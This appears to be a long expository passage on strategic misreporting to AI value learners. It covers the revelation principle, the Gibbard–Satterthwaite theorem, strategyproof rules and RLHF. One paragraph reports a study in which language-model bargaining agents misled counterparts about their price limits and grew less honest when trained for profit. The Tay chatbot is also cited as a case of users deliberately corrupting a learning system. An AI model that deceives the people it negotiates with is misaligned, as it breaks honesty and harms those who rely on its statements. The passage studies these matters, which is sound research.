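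People sometimes change their behavior around an AI even when they cannot influence it, so such a change does not prove that they are trying to steer it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered participants a box containing 1 dollar and a second box containing either 3 dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the second box contained money only if the AI had predicted they would take that box alone. Since the contents were fixed, taking both always paid a dollar more. Yet 41 of 100 people took only the second box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined its contents.

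### Tay, and how common strategic users are

The best-known case from a deployed system is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist remarks. Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours (Treiman et al., 2023). The episode shows that a system that learns from the public can attract people who write to it to influence what it learns, and that they can do serious damage quickly.

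The Tay episode is weak evidence of how common such people are, because the pranksters chose themselves and no one counted the users who chatted normally. It is also unclear whether the pranksters misreported their preferences. Someone who found a racist chatbot funny and taught it racist jokes was accurately showing what they wanted from Tay, although they gave a false picture of ordinary conversation. No comparison group talked to a version of Tay that did not learn, so no one knows how much of the abuse was meant to train it.

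Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expected strategic behavior by users to be rare. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, they argue that people who make or sell content have strong reasons to strategize because they compete for an audience, but that users will mostly pick whatever they like best from what the system offers. They reason that recommender systems are too complicated for users to work out how everyone else will react, and that users who do try to influence the results will often just be helping a favorite artist.

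Much of the disagreement with Cen and colleagues is about the word "strategic". Boutilier and colleagues reserve it for actions that anticipate how other agents will act or react. In their view, a listener who plays a song they do not much like in order to hear more from the same artist is usually just planning ahead. Cen and colleagues count almost exactly this behavior as strategic. Under either definition, the data are misleading for a system trying to learn what the listener likes.

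There is still a factual disagreement about how often people try to influence what others see, which Boutilier and colleagues do class as strategic. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other users' feeds. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between 23 and 41 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such behavior barely exists. But the survey counted anyone who had ever done this, and those people may do it with only a small fraction of their clicks.

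Some of this behavior helps other users. Fedorova and colleagues studied campaigns in which people deliberately engage with authors they believe the algorithm suppresses. In their model, a system with limited data learns the tastes of the majority and recommends popular items to everyone, including a minority who want something else. If enough majority users exaggerate their interest in a niche item, the system starts to recognize the minority's tastes. If they exaggerate too much, it misclassifies them as members of the minority. In a simulation with data from Goodreads, a book-review site, such a campaign improved recommendations for niche readers with little loss of overall accuracy.

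Interviews can reveal motives that surveys miss. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) reports interviews with mobile phone users about privacy. Thirteen participants had tried to disrupt the profiles that platforms had built of them, for example by browsing unusual content, clearing their history or reinstalling apps. One student had stopped searching freely for history content, fearing that a phone full of it would get in the way of studying for a different degree. Together, the studies suggest that many people occasionally steer their recommendations, but not that every click is calculated.

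### Chatbots and agents

There is much less evidence about systems that people instruct in words. No known experiment has given people a reason to distort their prompts, ratings or stored preferences for a chatbot or an AI agent and then measured whether they did. Recent research has found large gaps between what people say and what they want, but these gaps can be explained without strategic behavior.

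In the closest experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that as few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as a prompt the person had written to describe those preferences, mainly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. The gap between the two methods was largest among people whose choices tended to show the Allais paradox, a violation of the standard theory of decisions under risk. Participants also misjudged which method was more accurate and often chose the worse one.

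Wanting to make a good impression can also distort what people report. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people often cited quality and personalization to explain which emails they wanted help with, but neither predicted their actual preferences. The researchers suggest that people gave reasons that made them look like careful professionals. Such answers may be insincere, but they aren't meant to change what the assistant does.

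People's stated priorities can differ greatly from their ratings even when they have not misreported either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined PRISM, a public dataset in which people state their priorities for chatbots and also rate chatbot answers. Their priorities matched how they judged the qualities of those answers, but on average had almost no relation to text measurements meant to capture the same qualities. A developer who relied on the measurements might conclude that users were misreporting their priorities, when the developer had poorly translated words like "helpful" into features of a text.

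## The revelation principle and its conditions

The revelation principle is a central theorem of mechanism design. For any equilibrium of any rule, however complicated, there is a direct mechanism, in which people simply report their preferences, that has honest reporting as an equilibrium and gives everyone the same outcome. The theorem therefore limits what a designer can achieve when people distort their answers to a system and the designer tries to get honest ones through a cleverer survey, a game or a long conversation.

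*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) introduced the first version of the revelation principle, which applies to rules under which each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, several economists, including Roger Myerson in 1979, independently extended it to situations where people have only beliefs about what the others will do.

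### Building the honest version

The proof constructs the direct mechanism out of the old rule. Let g be the old rule, which turns messages into an outcome. Let s(t) be the message that a person with true preferences t sends in equilibrium, and S(T) the messages that the others send. The direct mechanism f collects everyone's reported preferences, works out the messages they would have sent, and applies the old rule:

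f(t, T) = g(s(t), S(T)).

Since s(t) is the person's best message in equilibrium, no other message m does better on average:

E[u(g(s(t), S(T)))] ≥ E[u(g(m, S(T)))].

One possible choice of m is s(r), the message the person would have sent if their preferences had been r. Substituting it gives

E[u(f(t, T))] ≥ E[u(f(r, T))],

which is the definition of incentive compatibility. As Myerson (1981) explains in *Optimal Auction Design*, a bidder who could gain by lying to the direct mechanism could already have gained under the old rule by "lying to himself". If s(t) was the best message whatever the others did, the same argument makes the direct mechanism strategyproof.

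A first-price auction shows the construction at work. Two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each knows their own value for the item and believes that the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the other bidder bids half their value, a bid of b (up to 1/2) wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v then expects to gain

2b(v − b),

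which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same.

The direct version asks both bidders for their values, sells to the one who reports more, and charges half of what the winner reported. If the other bidder is honest, a report of r wins with probability r and costs r/2, so the expected gain is r(v − r/2). This is largest at r = v. For a bidder whose true value is 0.8:

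| Reported value | Chance of winning | Price | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In the original auction, a bidder who bids their full value earns nothing. Reporting honestly is profitable in the direct version because the auction lowers the bid on the bidder's behalf. The direct version is still not strategyproof, because a bidder who knew that the other had reported 0.2 could report slightly more than 0.2 and pay only about 0.1.

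### What follows for a value learner

Suppose a designer wants a value learner to reach a certain outcome for each combination of true preferences. If no direct mechanism achieves this with honest reports in equilibrium, then no questionnaire, game or conversation achieves it in equilibrium either, because the designer could convert any that did into such a direct mechanism.

This makes it possible to prove that no mechanism can achieve some goals. In the piano sale, for example, Erika and Peter missed some worthwhile trades by naming prices at the same time. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no incentive-compatible mechanism that both sides join willingly can guarantee efficient trade, as Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) note in *Used Car Salesbots?*, a study of bargaining between AI agents. Unless someone subsidizes the sale, Erika and Peter cannot solve the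 problem by haggling for longer or by having chatbots haggle for them.

The principle does not guarantee honest answers to the questions a system already asks. The averaged thermostat, for example, asks people for their ideal temperature and gives them a reason to exaggerate it. An honest version may need tools that the existing system lacks. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyzes systems that score people's reports and use them to decide whom to approve. The equivalent honest mechanism adds a charge for approval. Without that charge, people report honestly only if the system ignores their reports, so any system of this type that screens people gives them a reason to inflate. Under a feasibility condition, this inflation does not reduce welfare, because the system can do as well with inflated reports as an unrestricted mechanism could with honest ones.

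### Commitment to the rule

The bidder who values the item at 0.8 reports that value honestly because the auction will charge 0.4. If the seller could change the price after hearing the report, they would charge almost 0.8, and a bidder who foresaw this would not report honestly. A developer who can use ratings for a new purpose after collecting them may create the same problem.

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, studied a designer who cannot fully commit and faces one person with private information. They found that the designer can still ask direct questions and make honesty one of the person's best strategies, but the person may lie some of the time. Doval and Skreta (2021) explain in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* that an honest report reveals everything to the designer, who cannot promise not to react, while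 occasional lies keep the designer uncertain. The problem can be worse with several people, but Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, showed that if payments are possible, the original principle still holds in Bester and Strausz's setting with several people unless two or more of them have private information.

Doval and Skreta proved a replacement for the revelation principle that applies when designers can commit to the current round but not to later ones. The mechanism receives an honest report in private and gives the designer only a limited signal, which amounts to an updated belief about the person. A store's assistant might hear a shopper's exact budget but tell the store only that it is probably above 100 dollars. Limiting what the store learns restores honest reporting, but only if the store cannot read the conversation.

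### Reports that cost something

The proof assumes that anyone can send any report without spending money or effort. According to *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), Green and Laffont were the first to note, in 1986, that the principle can fail if some people cannot send some reports. It can also fail if lying is possible but takes a lot of money or effort.

*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example in which Pam offers Beth a crate of produce. Beth wants to accept the crate if the produce is fresh or decent and reject it if the produce is rotten, but she can judge only by appearance, which Pam can improve with dyes and scents. Pam gains 20 if Beth accepts.

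| True quality | Cost of making it look decent | Cost of making it look fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0 | 10 |
| Rotten | 10 | 30 |

If Beth accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, Pam spends 10 to disguise rotten produce as decent and comes out 10 ahead. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, disguising rotten produce would cost more than it earns, so Pam doesn't do it. She still spends 10 to make decent produce look fresh, and Beth accepts it. Beth gets exactly the result she wants, but only because Pam misrepresents decent produce. No rule under which Pam leaves the produce alone can achieve this, because Beth would have to accept crates that look decent, and Pam can make rotten ones look decent for only 10.

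When reports take effort or money to make, a system that expects exaggeration can outperform every system that elicits honesty. This may matter for value learners that rely on demonstrations or listening time, which take effort to fake. Kephart and Conitzer (2021) worked out the conditions under which the revelation principle still holds. Where it fails, designers who consider only mechanisms that elicit honesty may miss the best one. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when some lies are impossible, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, which means that no fast general method is known.

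Kephart notes that the revelation principle still holds in a weak sense, because Beth could first ask Pam about the quality in words and then tell her how to present the crate. But this does not help Beth work out which presentation to request.

### Preferences too long to state

A direct mechanism can work out what a person would have done only if the person reports everything their behavior depended on. Reporting all of it is often impractical. In an auction of 20 items, a bidder may have a different value for each of 1,048,575 possible bundles, and no one can rank every text a chatbot might write. Real systems therefore ask a few questions and use the answers to choose the next ones. A series of short questions can achieve more than one short question, but it also gives people a reason to answer with the later questions in mind.

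In an example from *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019), a bidder values item A at 2 and item B at 1.1, but the auction has asked only about B and wrongly estimates that A is worth nothing to them. If the bidder is honest about B, they win it at a price of 1 and gain 0.1. If they claim B is worth only 0.9, the auction next asks them about A, which they win at the same price for a gain of 1. The lie also raises the total value to both bidders from 2.1 to 3, provided the auction has estimated the other bidder's values correctly. The auction's designers consider such lies implausible in practice, because bidders cannot easily predict the effect and can volunteer their value for A at the start.

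### Finding the equilibrium

To build the honest version, the designer must know how people would have behaved under the old rule. Halving each reported value is right for two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but with three such bidders, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the value. If the auction still halves the reports, a bidder who values the item at 0.6 and faces two honest rivals does best by reporting 0.8, which raises their expected gain from 0.108 to 0.128. The direct mechanism may also have dishonest equilibria alongside the honest one. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that the principle holds in every setting only for designers who assume that people will play the equilibrium the designer likes best.

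People must also recognize that honesty is in their interest. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, describes a 1987 experiment with two auctions that are equivalent in theory. Auctions ended at the predicted price 76 percent of the time when the price rose until only one bidder remained, but at most 20 percent of the time when bidders submitted sealed bids and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Li adds that if people are unsophisticated, a designer may profit from a complicated mechanism that confuses them.

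### AI delegates

An AI agent that bargains or bids for its user works like the mechanism in the proof. The user describes what they want, and the agent chooses which message to send, just as the direct auction turned a reported value of 0.8 into a bid of 0.40. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, points out that such an agent can learn from data what designers rarely know, including how others are likely to behave. But unlike the mechanism in the proof, the agent may have a different objective from the user's.

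Dube proved that the most a user can gain by lying to their agent is the difference between the result of an honest report and the best result any report could produce, so honesty is optimal exactly when this difference is zero. In the two-bidder auction, honesty is optimal if the agent bids half the reported value. If the agent bids the full value, the user does better by reporting half. A safety rule that limits bids to 40 percent of the reported value also gives users a reason to lie. If the item is worth 0.8 to a user, an honest report leads to a bid of only 0.32, but reporting 1.0 restores the ideal bid of 0.40. When Dube imposed a similar limit on language models from five providers, users stood to gain from inflated reports with every one. A designer could make the better bid impossible whatever the user reports, which can keep users honest but also prevents them from getting their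 best outcome.

Lying to an agent can backfire if the user does not know what it can do. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, imagine an email assistant whose designer has added a penalty for humor. A user gives humor a weight of 0.79 and professionalism a weight of about 0.61. If the assistant could write only a purely funny email or a purely professional one, an honest report would produce the professional one, so this user would do well to exaggerate their taste for humor. But suppose it can also write emails that mix the two:

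| Reported weight on humor | Humor in the email | Professionalism in the email | True value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (understated) | 1/2 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.79 (honest) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 (exaggerated) | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |

The best lie is now to understate the preference for humor, and exaggerating it is worse than honesty.

Users may have reason to lie even to an agent designed to maximize their profit. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied agents that learn to bid over many auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves in such an auction do best to bid their true value. Suppose, however, that a user values the item at 0.4 and a rival values it at 0.5, and both bid through agents. If both are honest with their agents, the user always loses. If the user reports a value of 1, their agent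 soon wins every time. The rival's agent then loses whatever it bids, so it has no reason to keep its bids close to 0.5. The average price falls to about 0.27, and the user gains about 0.13 per auction. In first-price auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users do best to be honest with their agents. These results are for two bidders and particular learning methods.

Even when users can safely be honest with their agents, the agents have reason to mislead others. In a test case from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a user selling a Honda Civic gives the agent an asking price of $15,000 and a true minimum of $12,000, and forbids it to reveal the minimum. The buyer then asks for the lowest acceptable price. The user has been completely honest with the agent so that it can bargain well while keeping the minimum from the buyer.

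Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how honest such agents are by having five language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over groceries. When only one side knew both sides' limits, another model rated that side's honesty about its own limit between 1.0 and 1.3 on a 0-to-4 scale, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The informed side's dishonesty did not help it get better deals, since the uninformed side captured 58 to 70 percent of the gains from trade. Training the agents to maximize profit made them better at bargaining but less honest.

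In the direct auction, a single trusted operator receives both bidders' true values. When each user has their own agent, only that agent receives the user's honest report. A value learner therefore gets honest reports if it observes what users tell their agents, but strategic ones if it learns from the agents' messages.

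## Where honest reporting cannot be guaranteed: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The revelation principle means that a designer who wants honest reports need only consider mechanisms that ask people directly for their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that very few of these are strategyproof. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

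The theorem concerns rules that pick one option based on each person's ranking of the options, without using chance or payments. If at least three options can win and people may have any ranking, then every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favorite among the options that can win. The dictator need not have any other power and could be, for example, the rater whose name comes first in the alphabet.

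The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, because a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option win. It also does not apply to the median thermostat, because each occupant likes a temperature less the farther it is from their ideal, which rules out many rankings.

### A proof for two people and three options

The following proof uses an approach that Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg published in 1990. Suppose Ann and Ben each rank A, B and C, the rule is strategyproof, and any of the three can win. For any fixed report from Ann, Ben's menu is the set of outcomes he can bring about by changing his own report. Ben must always get his favorite outcome on the menu, because otherwise he could lie to get it.

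1. Ann's favorite is always on Ben's menu. Say her favorite is A. Some pair of reports makes A win. If Ben sends his report from that pair, Ann can get A by sending hers, so an honest report must also get her A. Ben can therefore bring about A when Ann is honest.
2. The menu depends only on Ann's favorite. Suppose the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B gave Ben different menus. Both contain A, so one must contain another option, say B, that is missing from the other. If Ben ranks B first and A second, he gets B from one menu and A from the other. Ann would then send whichever ranking gets her A, even if it was false.
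3. The menu never has exactly two options. Suppose it contains only A and B when Ann puts A first. Let Ann's true ranking be A, C, B and Ben's C, B, A. Ben gets B, which Ann likes least. If Ann claims that C is her favorite, C appears on the menu and Ben gets it, which Ann prefers to B.
4. The menu cannot have one option for some of Ann's favorites and three for others. Suppose it contains only A when she puts A first, but all three options when she puts B first. Let her true ranking be B, A, C, and let Ben put C first. C wins, but Ann could have had A by claiming it as her favorite.

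Only two cases remain. Ann is the dictator if Ben's menu always contains only her favorite, and Ben is the dictator if it always contains all three options. The same steps work for more than three options, and induction extends the result to more than two people.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that an AI system is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favorite item from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. This menu description also applies to strategyproof systems that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover.

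### Sliders, ratings and free text

The main theorem of Gibbard's 1973 paper covers any kind of message, so a designer cannot do better by replacing rankings with something more expressive. If at least three outcomes are possible and no one is a dictator, some people will have no message that is best whatever the others send.

The argument, which Vlek sets out formally in *Allan Gibbard*, reuses the construction behind the revelation principle. If everyone had a best message for each ranking they might hold, the designer could ask for rankings and send those messages on people's behalf. This would be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to be a dictatorship.

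For example, suppose three users can each give a thumbs up to any number of answers. The answer with the most thumbs up wins, and ties go to the answer that comes first in the alphabet. One user likes A best, then B, then C, and has to decide whether to give a thumbs up to B as well as A.

| What the other two users approve | Winner if this user approves only A | Winner if this user approves A and B |
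|---|---|---|
| One approves B, the other C | A | B |
| One approves C, the other B and C | C | B |

The user does better by approving only A in the first case and both A and B in the second. Both choices fit the user's ranking, so neither is clearly a lie, but the user has to guess what the others will do. A slider from 0 to 100 allows more ways to rate B, but none is best in every case. The same problem arises if people write essays about what they want and a language model reads them all before choosing.

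Producing a whole ranking instead of a single winner doesn't help much either, although it gives the designer more room for compromise. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumed that people want the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs of options as possible. With three options, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements, is strategyproof. With five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats all voters alike and ranks one option above another whenever every voter does. The same is true for four options if the number of voters is a multiple of four. Lederer found the proof by computer search and confirmed the theorem with a proof checker. The shortest known version of the proof involves about 200 combinations of rankings.

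### Rules that use chance

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules without chance, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extends the result to rules that turn people's rankings into probabilities. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either only one person's ranking counts or only two fixed options can win.

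Gibbard gave three examples of strategyproof rules. The first draws one ballot at random and follows it. The second draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. The third flips a coin to decide which of these to use. Gibbard called all three unattractive, and the theorem shows that every other strategyproof rule is much like them.

Drawing a ballot at random and choosing its top option can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose one person values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and another values C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. Drawing a ballot gives each an expected value of 0.5, while choosing B would give each 0.9. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another must be a dictatorship in which the same person always decides.

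The 1977 theorem applies to ranked ballots. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) reached much the same conclusion for any finite set of messages, including ratings on a fixed scale and texts up to a maximum length. Fickinger and colleagues applied this version to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations, because the set of possible demonstrations is finite when the situations, actions and time steps are finite. If each person has a demonstration that is best whatever the others show, the system must be a lottery over rules that either let one person choose or limit the robot to two possible courses of action.

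### What strategyproofness costs RLHF

A reward model fitted to several people's comparisons is a rule for combining preferences, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, so these theorems also limit RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues calculated how much welfare a strategyproof method can lose. Suppose the best available answer gives k raters an average utility of about 1. In the worst case, any strategyproof method falls short of this by at least (k − 1)/k (Theorem 3.5), so it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare (Corollary 3.6). With ten raters, that is at most a tenth, however much data is collected.

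The proof turns elections into RLHF problems. Each option becomes an answer with its own feature, so that raters can have any ranking. A rater's favorite answer is worth 1 to them, their second choice is worth slightly less than 1, and the others are worth almost nothing. A strategyproof RLHF method applied to these problems is also a strategyproof voting rule. Therefore, if it doesn't use chance, it must either always follow the same rater or choose between only two answers.

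Both types of method can do very badly. Suppose the method follows the first of ten raters:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first rater | 1 | 0.99 |
| Value to each of the other nine | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 9.99 |

The method picks A because the first rater likes it very slightly better. A method that can choose only between two fixed answers may do even worse, because all ten raters might rank both near the bottom.

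Using chance does not improve the bound. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favorite, but they all share the same second choice. Following a randomly chosen rater never selects this compromise. A vote between two answers might, but the method has to work whichever answer is the compromise. With 1,000 candidate answers, at least one comes up in these votes no more than 0.2 percent of the time. If that answer is the compromise, the expected total is about 1.02, compared with nearly 10 for always choosing it.

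In these problems, a dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible total, because the dictator gets 1 and the total cannot exceed k. So no strategyproof method can guarantee a larger share of that total than letting one rater decide. But the proof assumes that raters might hold any ranking, and designers can do much better when preferences have a simpler structure.

### How often a lie would help

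The theorem guarantees only that someone could gain by lying in some situation, not that such situations are common. In very small groups, they are fairly common. Suppose three people vote for one of three options, and a lottery settles ties. If the other two people vote for B and C, someone who likes A best can create a three-way tie by voting for A, or make B win by voting for B. They gain by lying if they value B more than the average of the three options. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a third of all possible preferences are manipulable in this election. The share falls to a ninth if people care as much about the immediate value of what they vote for as about the result. This might apply to a person who demonstrates a task, because the way they do it affects them directly.

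For larger groups, mathematicians have studied how often lying can help when each voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. They measure how far a rule is from being unmanipulable by ε, the share of cases in which its result would have to change to make it unmanipulable. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. With n voters, the chance that someone can gain by lying is at least proportional to ε⁶/n, so it may shrink as the group grows, but only slowly. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009) proves a similar result for rules that choose among four or more options and treat them all alike.

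Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. For k options, they proved that the chance is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

With ten voters, three options and an ε of 0.1, the bound is less than one in 10²⁰⁰. Mossel and Rácz wanted to show that the chance does not shrink exponentially and did not try to make the bound tight, so the formula is not useful for estimating how often people can manipulate a real vote.

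Groups can change a result by misreporting their preferences more often than individuals can. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) reviews research on how often a group can manipulate elections in which votes are random, under plurality, Borda, approval voting and many other common rules. For example, if 10,000 people choose between the two leading options by flipping coins, the margin is usually around 100 votes. A lie that moves the margin by one vote changes the result less than 1 percent of the time, but 200 people telling the same lie could overturn about 95 percent of results. The group would need to be much larger when opinion clearly favors one option.

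All these results concern votes in which most small changes have no effect. But in a system that averages people's reports, like the office thermostat, every report moves the outcome a little, so people can usually gain by lying. Many value learners work more like this than like an election.

### What the liar needs to know

People also need to know which lie will help. In the election with three voters, suppose someone values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0. If they consider all combinations of the others' votes equally likely, an honest vote for A is best, with an expected value of 0.78 compared with 0.69 for a vote for B. If they learn that the others will split between B and C, voting for B instead of A raises their expected value from 0.60 to 0.80.

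Not knowing how others report their preferences can therefore keep people honest, but how much they know depends on what the system reveals. Published polls and leaderboards show which options are close, and a chatbot's answers give some idea of what earlier raters taught it.

Finding the best lie could also take too much computation. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) studied a manipulator who already knows every other vote, and found a simple method that works for many common rules, including plurality and Borda. The manipulator ranks their preferred winner first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that would not overtake the preferred winner from that place. If no option fits, the manipulator cannot make their choice win.

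Suppose a rater prefers A, then B, C and D, and the system uses a Borda count that gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The other raters have given A, B, C and D totals of 1, 6, 8 and 3. If the rater ranks honestly, C beats B 9 to 8. The rater cannot make A win, because A can reach only 4 points, but can make B win by ranking B first, A second, D third and C last. B then has 9 points and C has 8, while A and D have too few points to win from any position.

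Bartholdi and colleagues also found that a rule called second-order Copeland resists this method. Ordinary Copeland compares the options two at a time and scores each by its wins minus its losses. The second-order version breaks ties by adding up the scores of the options each tied option has beaten. Chess federations use similar tie-breaks. Under the second-order rule, moving an option up the ballot can also help its rivals, and the problem of finding a successful lie is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

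This protection is weak because it concerns the hardest cases, with many options, whereas someone facing five options has only 120 rankings to try. For more options, Mossel and Rácz proved that randomly shuffling four neighboring options on a random ballot produces a useful lie with a probability that shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow. The guaranteed probability is again tiny, but it rules out using computational difficulty to hide nearly all useful lies. Fickinger and colleagues showed that the demonstrators in the robot example can also find their best lie quickly.

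### How much a lie can change

Even one rater's lies can do serious harm. The cycling enthusiast who exaggerated about bullet points destroyed almost all the available welfare. But this was an extreme case, and the liar's own gain was small.

Lederer measured how much a voter can gain by lying when a rule produces a full ranking. A voter's utility is the number of pairs of options that the final ranking puts in the voter's preferred order, and the incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can increase that utility. With ten options, and so 45 pairs, the ratio for the Kemeny rule is between 35 and 45. For Borda and other rules that give points for each position, the ratio has no limit, because a voter whose utility would be zero under honest reporting can get a positive utility by lying. The Minimal Compromise rule, which sorts options by the worst position that any voter gives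 them, has a ratio of 8.

These ratios describe each rule's worst case and do not measure how much other people lose. They matter because lying takes effort, and people may not bother to work out a lie if the rule keeps the possible gain small. In markets where buyers' utilities are linear, for example, a lie can at most double a buyer's utility. Designers cannot count on similar protection from common ranking rules, because their ratios are high.

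### Manipulable rules in practice

Even where the theorem applies, voters may be honest out of habit or principle, or because they do not see an opportunity to gain by lying. Rules other than dictatorship can also work reasonably well when people do lie. If everyone exaggerates strategically, averaging the reports of a large group still gives an outcome within a quarter of the scale's length of the true average. A designer might reasonably prefer averaging to a strategyproof rule that follows one person.

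Strategyproof rules may also do better on real preferences than the worst cases suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* tested random dictatorship, the rule that draws one person's ballot, on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. In theory, this rule can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, for example when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. That pattern did not appear in the four datasets, and the rule lost only a limited share of welfare. In the kidney and food datasets, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt, so the person drawn would often have made a choice that the others also liked. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were worse off than if the system had chosen between answers at random, but this was also true under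 standard RLHF and under the rule that maximizes total welfare.

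## Rules that make honesty the best reply: medians, separate votes and random choice

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but real preferences often have more structure. For example, few people who want the office at 25 degrees would prefer 15 to 20. A rule that only has to handle the more likely rankings can be strategyproof without making anyone a dictator.

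### The median thermostat

A person's preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the options along a line so that the person has a single favorite and, of any two options on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. The person may rank options on opposite sides either way, so someone whose ideal temperature is 20 degrees may prefer 18 to 23 or 23 to 18.

In the office with ideals of 18, 20 and 25, a thermostat that follows the median (middle) report sets the room to 20. The occupant who wants 20 has nothing to gain by misreporting. The one who wants 25 can report 30 or 37, but the median stays at 20, and a report below 20 would only make the room colder. The same holds in reverse for the occupant who wants 18. Whatever the others report, a person who misreports can move the median only away from their own ideal. Nor can a group misreport in a way that benefits all its members. To make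 the room colder than 20, someone who wants at least 20 would have to report less than 20 and would be worse off.

The plain median is one of a family of such rules. A designer can add fixed votes, known as phantoms, and take the median of the real and fixed votes. With two phantoms at 15 degrees, the office always gets the lowest of the three ideals, and with two at 30 it gets the highest. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that every strategyproof rule that treats people alike and uses only their reported ideals is a median of this kind. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) recovers his result and extends it to some preferences with several dimensions.

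Taking the median of the three occupants' reports and two phantom votes, at 20 and 25, gives the same temperature as the averaging thermostat does when all three occupants exaggerate strategically on a dial from 15 to 30. As the revelation principle implies, a designer who is satisfied with that result can get it from honest reports and also learn what people want.

The median does not reflect how strongly people feel. If each degree away from their preferred temperature causes the third occupant three units of discomfort and the others one, total discomfort is 17 at 20 degrees and 12 at 25, but the median is still 20. The third occupant cannot report the extra discomfort, and if the thermostat took such reports into account, everyone would have a reason to claim extra discomfort.

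The median also beats any other temperature in a two-way majority vote. An option that beats every other option this way is called a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests replacing Borda-like averaging in RLHF with rules that choose such winners, as these are harder to manipulate. In the earlier example with five raters, two of them made B win the Borda count by ranking C above A. A Condorcet rule would still have chosen A, which beats both B and C by three votes to two. But when preferences are not single-peaked, there may be no Condorcet winner, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then guarantees that some other lie will work.

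### Two peaks and linked dials

Under the median rule, honesty may not be the best reply for someone whose preferences have two peaks. Suppose the third occupant likes 25 degrees best but would rather have 18 than 20, because the building allows personal heaters when the room is below 19. If they honestly report 25, the median is 20, but if they report 18, the median is 18, which they like better.

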